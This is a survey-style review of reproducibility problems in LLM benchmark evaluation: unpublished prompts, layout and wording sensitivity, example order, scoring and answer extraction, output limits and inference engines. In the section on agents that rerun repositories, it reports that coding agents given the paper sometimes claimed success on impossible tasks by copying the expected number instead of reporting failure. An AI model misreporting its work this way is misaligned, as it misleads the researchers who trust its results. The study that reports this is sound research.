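In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) compared their own test results with scores that Meta and Mistral AI had published without the prompts. Meta had reported that its Llama2-13B model scored 0.29 on GSM8K, or 29% of questions correct. Battle and Gollapudi got 0.07 with a template that asked for just the numerical answer, and 0.43 with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.41 in their tests, against a reported 0.52. They could only speculate about the reasons for the differences.

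The gap may have causes other than the prompt. They used the chat version of Llama2-13B, and Meta's figure may be for the base model. They also used only about 15% of the test set, and the 0.43 came from a prompt that software had optimised for this model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a score of 0.43 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.035. With Meta's prompts, they could have held the wording constant and checked the other explanations one at a time. Without those prompts, a reader cannot tell whether the 0.29 is inaccurate or accurately measures something slightly different.

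### Retesting published prompting techniques

Some papers study the prompt itself, claiming, for example, that a certain phrase makes models reason better. In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) retested six such techniques and found almost no statistically significant effects.

An earlier version from 2024, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, covers five of the techniques and describes the method in detail. The team chose 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, checked them by hand and gave them to six models with and without each technique. It used the original prompts where available and otherwise wrote new ones from the published descriptions.

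Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved accuracy by an average of about 36% in the original study, but made no difference on average in the retest. Telling the model to act as an expert improved accuracy by about 1%. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models significantly but none of the others.

The claim for EmotionPrompting, which adds lines such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts, looked weak even before the retest. The study that introduced the technique reported a relative improvement of 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from its published numbers that the average improvement across all benchmarks was only 2.58%. The original study had emphasised the results of the best of 11 emotional phrases instead of averaging over them all.

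These experiments test replicability, not reproducibility. Vaugrante and colleagues used different questions, mostly newer models and in some cases different wording, so their results cannot show that the original numbers were wrong. With a complete repository, rerunning the "step by step" study on the models of 2022 might still produce the 36% improvement. The retest shows that the improvement does not carry over to later models and other questions, which matters more to someone deciding how to write a prompt today.

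The models' default behaviour is a likely reason. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the "step by step" instruction and 931 with it, so the model was probably already writing out some reasoning in the control condition. Battle and Gollapudi's control template, by contrast, told the model to give only a number, and chain-of-thought prompting made a very large difference compared with that control. The two findings are compatible because their baselines differed.

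Released prompts make this kind of explanation easier to test. Rudyk and colleagues took three types of prompt from the published set, created two more and ran all five on older and newer models from three families. The newer GPT model gained little from elaborate prompts and sometimes did worse with them, while both Qwen models benefited from some. Since the prompts and tasks were the same, the differences must come from the models or from chance. Age does not explain all of them, however, because the older Mistral model was also much smaller, with 7 billion parameters compared with 123 billion in the newer one.

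Small details of the set-up can also affect results unrelated to prompting techniques. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated reasoning models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found that scores on mathematical benchmarks are highly sensitive to these details.

### AI agents that rerun repositories

Much of the work in these studies was installing old software and fixing file paths, and AI agents can now do a lot of it. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, measures this ability. At its hardest level, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the experiments and answer questions about the results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 comparison of agents, GPT-4.1 solved 33.3% of these tasks and GPT-5 solved 26.7%. By June 2026, one agent in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had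 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and several others had solved 38.

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Nadgir and colleagues had found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could copy from existing files without running anything. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the corrected tasks with the benchmark's original scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex.

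The benchmark's creators included only repositories they had already verified, so a score of 100% does not mean that agents can reproduce every paper. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) made a similar selection in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. From 54 papers, they kept results that came out identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because material was missing. Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8%. Many of the repositories still had missing packages or hard-coded file paths, and Claude Code got all of them to run without human help.

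Agents of this kind might have fixed the four papers in Angermeir and colleagues' study that had only repairable faults, raising the number of working studies from five to nine out of 69. They could not have restored a withdrawn model. They might have rewritten missing scripts, but the result would have been partly a replication. Angermeir and colleagues stopped short of recommending automated reruns because language models were not yet good at them, but models are now good at rerunning complete repositories.

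Reruns by people are also becoming faster. In a small randomised experiment with 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that working with an agent cut the time needed by about half. The true reduction is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone had not finished by the three-hour limit.

Agents can, however, report success when a rerun has failed. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave them the published paper along with the files, Claude Code's accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's from 100% to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the failure. Withholding the paper avoids this, but an agent needs it to check whether the code implements the method the paper describes. *PaperRepro* (2026) presents a system built for that check.

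Writing the code from the paper alone is harder still. In early results from PaperBench, which tests this on machine-learning papers, the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. Those results predate the coding agents that did well on CORE-Bench.

Automated reruns could also help with the selection problem. A researcher can run an agent on the same paper twice, once with a particular file and once without it, so differences between authors don't affect the comparison. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with the paper's text, and including it raised Codex's accuracy from 62.1% to 65.4% over all tasks. The same design would work for prompts, although none of these studies has tried it.

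## How far do scores move when the wording and layout of a prompt are not specified?

Battle and Gollapudi could not tell how much of the gap between their scores and Meta's came from the missing prompt. Other researchers have measured the effect by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the surrounding text. The differences they found range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 80 points. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers and calculated the spread in scores.

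### What an unpublished prompt leaves open

Two instructions can ask for the same thing in different words. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use this pair, each followed by a statement to check:

```
Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.
Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.
```

Layout covers separators, capital letters, line breaks and the labels on answer options. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, compared these two layouts on a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains:

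```
passage:{}\n answer:{}
passage {}\n answer {}
```

The braces mark where text is inserted. The second layout differs from the first only in using spaces instead of colons, yet accuracy was 4.3% with the first and 82.6% with the second.

The few-shot examples can also vary. A team that wants five solved problems in its GSM8K prompt could use the first five training questions or randomly draw one of about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ possible sets. Studies of layout usually hold the examples fixed. Sclar and colleagues drew them at random for each task, then kept the same examples in the same order across layouts, so their figures don't measure the effect of choosing different examples.

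The label "five-shot" means that a prompt includes five examples, but it doesn't specify their order, and five examples can be arranged in 120 ways. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, with the same five examples in different orders on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. With the examples numbered from 0 to 4, the model scored 35.8% in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 69.8% in the order 4, 1, 3, 0, 2.

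### Mean, range and worst case

Suppose a team runs one model on one benchmark with T templates and gets the scores S₁, S₂ and so on up to S_T. It can summarise them like this:

```
mean       = (1/T) × (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_T)
range      = highest score − lowest score
worst case = lowest score
```

Many papers call the range the "spread". Adding templates can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range over 320 templates is not comparable with a range over five.

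In this invented example, two models take the same test with four templates (scores in per cent):

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Mean | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 74 | 61 | 75 | 72 | 17 | 61 |
| Model B | 72 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 2 | 70 |

A paper that used only template 1 would put model A ahead by six points, and a paper that used only template 3 would put model B ahead by nine. Both results would be reproducible. Model A has a slightly better mean score, but a company whose customers write their own prompts might prefer model B because its worst score is better.

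### FormatSpread and the largest layout effects

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that estimates the range of scores over many layouts. It divides a layout into a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, a slot for text and the spacing between fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals. The tool then uses a set of rules to generate combinations of these parts, keeping the same descriptors so that the meaning should not change.

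Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of computation, so FormatSpread tests layouts on small batches of questions. It uses half its computation to look for the best layout, choosing each layout with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. It uses the other half to search for the worst layout in a similar way. For a task with 320 layouts and 2,500 questions, this estimated the range of scores to within two points, using 5% of the computation needed for the full test.

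"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measured how much scores varied with prompt layout on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote the abstract's figure of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the largest gap in the paper is 87.6 points, on one task with LLaMA-2-70B, 320 layouts and one example in the prompt. The median gap for that model was much smaller, at 17.1 points. GPT-3.5, also with 320 layouts, had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

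Even when scores vary only moderately between layouts, the ranking of two models can reverse. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the result by at least two points. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who tested only one of the layouts would have had good grounds to conclude, wrongly, that one model was better in general.

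Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the valid options. This method always selects one of the options, so unreadable output cannot explain the 4.3% in the stereotype task. But it does not show what the model would have written if asked to generate an answer. The choice of scoring method mattered, since a single layout change moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases with probability scoring and in 24% when the software matched the opening of the generated text.

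### The order of the examples

Verma tried the examples in five orders and got scores of 35.8%, 51.0%, 48.0%, 69.8% and 68.9%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 34-point range. The lowest score came from the order in which the examples appeared in the source, which a team would probably use by default.

The range comes from one model and five of the 120 possible orders, and Verma does not treat it as an estimate of the usual effect. The results list only accuracies, so it is unclear whether the low-scoring orders led to wrong answers or to answers the scorer could not parse. Either way, someone trying to reproduce the 69.8% would need to know the order.

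### What a span of 74.7 points measures

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the test questions in GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems, with about 20 versions of each question on average. They report an average span of 74.7 points over the three benchmarks and eight open models. They calculated this span from individual questions, and it is not a range between templates.

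Their best case is the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one version, including the original, and their worst case is the share it answered correctly in every version. The span between them is the share of questions the model answered correctly in some versions but not others.

The span between the best and worst cases in Thakur and colleagues' method can be much larger than the range between scores. In an invented test with four questions and two wordings, a model gets questions 1 and 2 right with the first wording and questions 3 and 4 right with the second. It scores 50% both times, so the range is zero. By Thakur and colleagues' method, the best case is 100% and the worst case is 0%, a span of 100 points, because the model gets each question right with one wording and wrong with the other.

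The worst-case score also depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version of a question would score about 95% on any one version but would get only 36% of questions right in all 20. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions and 38.2% in the worst case, but its score under a typical rewording could still be high.

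Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for changing the whitespace. The kinds of rewording that caused the most failures were largely the same across models, so some of the effect is systematic.

The exact size of the span is less certain. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked that the correct answer had not changed and marked the responses. Thakur and colleagues did not compare these decisions with human ones, which they call the most important open question about their numbers. When they used a different model for all three tasks, the average span fell to about 60 points. In one example, Phi-4 replies to a reworded problem that it has too little information. The paper abbreviates the problem and omits the measurements, so a reader cannot tell whether the reply was wrong.

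They also ran each version only once, at temperature 0, and attributed every change to the wording. Since temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output, they would have needed to run the original questions twice to find out how many answers change without any rewording.

Their claim that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain follows largely from the 100% cap on scores, since a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven percentage points.

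### Moving the instruction

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared whole templates. They tested small open models on five benchmarks, with 500 questions and five templates per benchmark. The position of the instruction had the clearest effect. Most templates kept it next to the text to be classified, while one put the instruction and the list of labels first and asked for the answer at the end.

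The second arrangement lowered accuracy for all five main models, by 6.1 to 47.1 points, on two tasks with short inputs: sorting news items by topic and judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive. On two reasoning benchmarks, it changed accuracy by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a short text separated from its instruction as something to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this. The templates they print for the reasoning tasks also differ in wording, so position may not be the only cause.

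Their largest range, 91.6 points for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on the film-review task, needs a different explanation. Guessing between the task's two possible answers would score about 50%, but a range this wide means that at least one template scored below 9%. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its output was limited to 32 tokens, so most of its responses to that template probably ended before they reached an answer.

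### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven chat models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the responses first by conventional methods and then with an LLM judge, a second language model that uses the question and the reference answer to decide whether a response is correct.

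The contrast was largest for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, and the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the judge, which may be a misprint for 1.7, because 12 scores with a range of 17 must have a standard deviation of at least about 3.5.

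Rankings also became more stable. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so templates still often ranked the models differently. The paper also reports a higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA, but that includes three commercial models that the conventional method could not score.

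This is strong evidence that a large range in scores does not always reflect what a model can do. But in the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options while the judge read generated text, so the two methods differed in what they scored as well as how strictly they marked it. The comparison gives good reason to distrust probability scoring for chat models, but it does not separately test rules that extract an answer from text.

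On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the conventional scoring method already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and rankings were almost equally stable with and without the judge. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a scoring fault in their own experiment. One template that asked for step-by-step reasoning appeared to reduce average accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 79.6% to 14.2%, but a better rule for extracting answers from the same outputs gave 75.5%.

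The prompt given to an LLM judge can also vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings and ran each wording twice, so they could subtract the disagreement that occurs even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less consistent than it was. A range of scores across templates can measure prompt sensitivity only if the templates have the same meaning.

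In another experiment, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave a judge 100 instructions for comparing four models, and the ranking changed with 36% of them. Judging was harder here than in Hua and colleagues' study, where the judge had a reference answer to compare with each response and human annotators largely agreed with it. Hua and colleagues also tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and the average scores of six of the seven models changed by less than 0.2 points. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points with a GPT judge and 2.0 points when it judged its own responses.

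### Which findings survive

Despite the objection, individual answers do change with the template. In Hua and colleagues' human check, only 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Total scores could remain stable because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as in the invented four-question test. The frequent changes in single answers that Thakur and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the nearly constant totals that Hua and colleagues found.

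In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that comparing templates by their scores on a whole dataset misses much of this variation. On average, the gap between the best and worst templates was 54% smaller on a whole dataset than the average gap on a single question, because different questions had different best and worst templates. The models had received additional training for these experiments, so the percentage may differ for ordinary chat models.

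Large differences in total scores remain a problem for reproduction, whatever their cause. Many published results use probability scoring or strict extraction, and a reader who uses the original scorer but guesses the prompt template can get a very different score. The cause matters more for claims about ability. If a better scorer removes most of the variation between templates, the original low scores were poor evidence that the model could not do the task.

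Verma's result on the order of examples remains open, because Hua and colleagues varied the wording, the answer format and the way the template requested a response, but did not report testing example order. Rescoring Verma's outputs with a judge would show how much of the 34-point range remains. The same check would be useful for Karmakar and Chatterjee's results on the position of the instruction.

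### Are newer models less sensitive?

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that changing the prompt barely moved the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a prompt that assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests confirmed that the prompts were equivalent to within two points for both models.

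Scores this close to 100% have little room to move, but two small models that scored between 56% and 64% also had ranges of only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Their results were too noisy for Ku to establish equivalence, but Ku found no significant difference either. The model with the 1.3-point range is a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model of the same kind as the one with a 91.6-point range in Karmakar and Chatterjee's film-review test. It produced full reasoning traces in Ku's experiment, which suggests that the earlier range was due more to the output limit than to an unstable model. The tasks also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

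Ku's other small model had a range of 16.9 points on a separate test of 77 questions. The difference was statistically significant but did not recur on the larger set. A wide range on a short test should therefore be replicated before anyone attributes it to the prompts.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that almost all chat models are less sensitive than the corresponding base models on ARC, and that sensitivity drops substantially when the prompt contains one example instead of none. It also reports that smaller models are more sensitive, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship with size among ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between size and range was between −0.24 and 0.47, depending on the benchmark, and none was statistically significant. In a sample this small, scoring problems and differences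 between model families may hide a moderate effect of size.

These results suggest that recent chat and reasoning models probably give more stable total scores than the models of 2023, at least when the output limit lets them finish and the scorer extracts their answers correctly. The evidence mostly concerns wording and answer format on questions with short, definite answers. It does not justify leaving the prompt out of a paper, particularly when two models differ by only a point or two.

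### No template is best for every model

Requiring everyone to use the same good template would make scores easier to reproduce, but the comparison could still favour whichever model happened to suit that template. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a layout worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 templates and found no MMLU subject in which the same templates consistently worked better across models.

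Sadrieh found something similar for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Each model was trained on a single template per dataset, and the template that gave the best results was the same for two small models on only about 30% of datasets. With an average of about six templates to choose from, chance alone would produce agreement roughly one time in six, so the agreement was higher than chance but too low to rely on. Because the experiment compared templates for training, it supports the results on testing only indirectly.

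### Evaluation over many prompts

If no single template is fair to every model, researchers can run several and report the distribution of scores, as Mizrahi and colleagues argued in *State of What Art?* (2024). According to Sadrieh's summary, their study covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They proposed measures such as the average score over many templates.

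The obvious objection to testing many prompt templates is the amount of computation required. Running 100 templates on each of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU takes 1.4 million model calls.

PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues introduced, fills only a small sample of the cells. It spreads the sample so that each template and each question gets roughly the same number of tests. It then estimates the chance of a correct answer in every other cell with a formula from educational testing:

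```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_t − β_j)))
```

Here θ_t is the quality of template *t*, and β_j is the difficulty of question *j*. If a template does well on difficult questions, its estimated quality rises, and the formula predicts better results for it on untested questions. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as whether it contains colons, so that results from one template help predict those from similar ones. The method combines the observed answers with the predictions to estimate each template's score, and these scores form the distribution.

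Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete tables of results. They could estimate the distribution over 100 MMLU templates with roughly 28,000 calls, about as many as two ordinary runs. The median was fairly easy to estimate, but the best and worst templates needed more data. The basic formula has no term for templates that suit some questions but not others, which Sadrieh's results suggest are common. This omission should affect predictions about single answers more than estimates of a template's average score.

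A distribution of scores can be summarized by several different numbers. Polo and colleagues suggest the median as a measure of typical performance. The 95th percentile approximates what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile what a user with no such skill might get. Anyone claiming that one model is better than another then has to specify which of these they are comparing, as with the mean and the worst case in the invented example.

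In their MMLU data, the averages over all subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within individual subjects, most models' scores had an average range of about ten points across templates. One template was enough to identify the best model overall, but a claim about performance in a single subject, such as law, would need several.

The distribution also depends on which templates go into the pool, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them. For MMLU, they generated variants with Sclar and colleagues' method, which changes layout. Such a pool would not show the effect of reordering the few-shot examples. A paper that reports a median over 100 templates therefore needs to release all 100, along with the examples in the order the model received them.

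## Why are prompts not enough without the evaluation code?

If a team releases all its templates and few-shot examples but not its code, another group can reuse the prompts but still has to guess the model's software, the settings and the answer extractor. Several researchers have kept the prompts the same and changed one of these parts at a time. Many of the changes moved scores by only a point or two, but a few lowered them so far that a capable model appeared to have no ability on the test.

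### The limit on output length

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions under seven limits on the number of new tokens. The weights, prompts, decoding and scoring rule stayed the same.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
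| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of eight output tokens, the model got one question right. With a limit of 256, it finished about 41% of its outputs but answered nearly 52% of the questions correctly. So at least a tenth of its answers were marked correct even though the limit cut the output off, probably because the model had already given its answer and was still writing.

Raising the limit further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven final answers, and none became correct. Most outputs ended on their own, so the average length grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous limit adds few tokens on this benchmark, but a reader who has only the prompts cannot tell whether the original team set one.

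Some released code still contains token limits meant for one-letter answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on them. One benchmark, SecEval, allows five tokens per answer. They ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejected all 2,189 requests because it requires a limit of at least 16. The evaluation code stored the error messages as the model's responses and searched them for the letters A to D. A few letters happened to match the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

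The stop rule can have the same effect. The code for RedSage-Bench, another of the eight, ends the output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break came before any answer, so every output was empty and the score was 0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop rule, allowed longer outputs and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer, the score rose to 85.9%.

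### Finding the answer in the output

Verma also generated one set of GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored it with three extractors, so the differences in score came only from the extractors.

| Extractor | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the last number in the output | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Takes the number after the four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
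| Looks for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and otherwise takes the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The robe example showed the weaknesses of the first two rules: a number in a closing remark misleads the last-number rule, and the hash-sign rule misses any answer without the signs. On these outputs, the last-number rule found 33 more correct answers. The phrase rule looks the most flexible and did by far the worst, because it often picked up a step in the working. Suppose a model writes:

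```
White fiber: 2 / 2 = 1
The robe takes 3 bolts.
#### 3
```

A rule of this kind can stop at "= 1" and return `1`, although both of the other rules return `3`.

Verma describes the three rules in words but does not supply their code, so another team could easily write a phrase rule that gives a figure other than 54.59%. The length experiment also used Qwen3-8B with a 512-token limit and the same version of vLLM, but its reported accuracy was 92.04%, higher than all three figures here. Some other part of the set-up must have differed, but neither chapter identifies it.

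The extractor can also reverse a comparison between models. RedSage-Bench's code calculates three scores from the same outputs, and its developers do not say which is official. "Exact match" requires the whole output to equal the reference answer, while "prefix match" requires only the beginning to match. The two scores differed by less than two points for six of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested. They differed by between 24.5 and 79.7 points for the other four, which tended to give the answer letter and then continue in prose. RedSage-Qwen3, a model specialised in security, scored 10.8% by exact match and 86.0% by prefix match, while a rival, Foundation-Sec, scored 79.1% by both.

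*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching extractor found no answer in a model's output. On MMLU, this happened in 94.1% of outputs from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model but 1.2% from the 9-billion version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge and 25.2% on GPQA. Some of these outputs may have contained no answer. But if the scorer marks them all as wrong, the benchmark partly measures how well each model follows a format.

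Some scorers leave such outputs out of the calculation instead. One task in CTI-Bench asks models to assign a software flaw to a standard category, and its released code divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable ones. Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so it scored 100%. If the scorer counts all 1,000 questions, the same outputs score 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues ran the task with a set-up that suited it.

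Even the final averaging can affect a model's score. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging MMLU's 57 subject scores, instead of averaging over all its questions, changes the result by several percentage points, and that researchers often don't report which method they used.

### Generated answers or probabilities

Multiple-choice tests can also be scored in two ways, by letting the model write its answer or by comparing the probabilities of the options. Verma gave Qwen3-14B the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four set-ups, three of which produced scores within two points of each other. When the model wrote its answer after a chat template, it scored 77.20% with no examples and 75.20% with five. When the software compared the probabilities of the options after a plain prompt with five examples, the model scored 75.80%.

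In the fourth, the software applied the chat template and compared the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of the reply. The score was 21.10%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A plain prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. After a chat template, the model starts a new turn and might begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The letter probabilities at the first token are then a poor guide to which option the model would choose.

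Verma repeated the comparison on two other models and found much smaller gaps between this method and generated answers. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, compared with about 56 for Qwen3-14B. The reason for the difference is unknown, but it could be the chat templates, how each model splits the letters into tokens, or training. Because the gap varies by model, a reader can't correct for the scoring path by adding a fixed number of points.

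Which method gives the higher score also varies by model and benchmark. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it wrote its answers and 86.6% when the software compared probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written answers and 59.2% with probabilities. On 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, another benchmark in the same audit, Qwen3.6 instead did better with probabilities (80.0%) than with written answers (57.0%). The median difference across RedSage-Bench and these MMLU questions was 2.8 points, so the large gaps are exceptions. But a team that has only the prompts cannot tell whether its model would show such a gap.

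### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran on the LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted code written by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares both programs with HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness. All three used the same questions and five few-shot examples.

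| | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Introduces the questions and names the subject | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Scoring rule | The right letter must be more probable than the other three letters | The model must produce the right letter as its output | The right letter and the full text of its answer must be more probable than the other full answers |

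The scoring rules differ more than their short descriptions suggest. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that ranks the right letter above the other three but assigns the highest next-token probability to the word "Zygote". The original code gives the model a point, while HELM does not. Like the original code, the harness does not take into account what the model would have written.

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
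|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the harness than with the original code. Hugging Face calls this a 30% difference because it measures the gap relative to the lower score. Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA-65B by almost eight points with the original code but led it by about four in the harness. The harness gave the weakest models higher scores than the other two programs did, so it was not simply stricter.

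This episode does not show the separate effects of the prompt and the scoring rule, because the harness differed from the original code in both. But the scores suggest that the scoring rule caused the difference. GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, and did better when the software scored the text of the answers. GPT-NeoX-20B also did better with answer-text scoring in tests by Biderman and colleagues. However, different scoring rules can also produce similar results. The original code and HELM used different rules with almost the same prompts, and their scores differed by at most 2.4 points on the eight models tested.

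Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, so the leaderboard's old and new MMLU scores could not be compared. Someone who had only the prompts from Meta and the leaderboard would have seen that they differed by a few words and had little reason to suspect the scoring code.

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) ran 25 models with the same set-up and published every prompt and prediction. Their scores differed from the developers' own by up to five points. All eight models available only through a company's service scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than reported, while 16 of the 17 open models scored within two points of the reported figure.

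Companies may have chosen set-ups that suited their models, or the standard set-up may have suited them poorly. Mai and Liang had to reformat the prompts for Claude 2, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. They also required every model to generate its answer as text, because many companies' services do not return token probabilities. An outside tester therefore sometimes cannot use the original scoring method, even when it is known.

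### The inference engine

The software that runs the model is even easier to overlook. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open models on four benchmarks with five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and, as a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. Each run used the same weights, prompts, GPU type and number format, with temperature 0 and one prompt at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (in per cent) across the six programs on two of the benchmarks.

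| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.45–90.83 | 34.81–38.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30–84.53 | 22.22–25.76 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.72–91.81 | 40.15–45.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87–78.47 | 27.27–35.86 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.01–94.39 | 69.28–72.73 |

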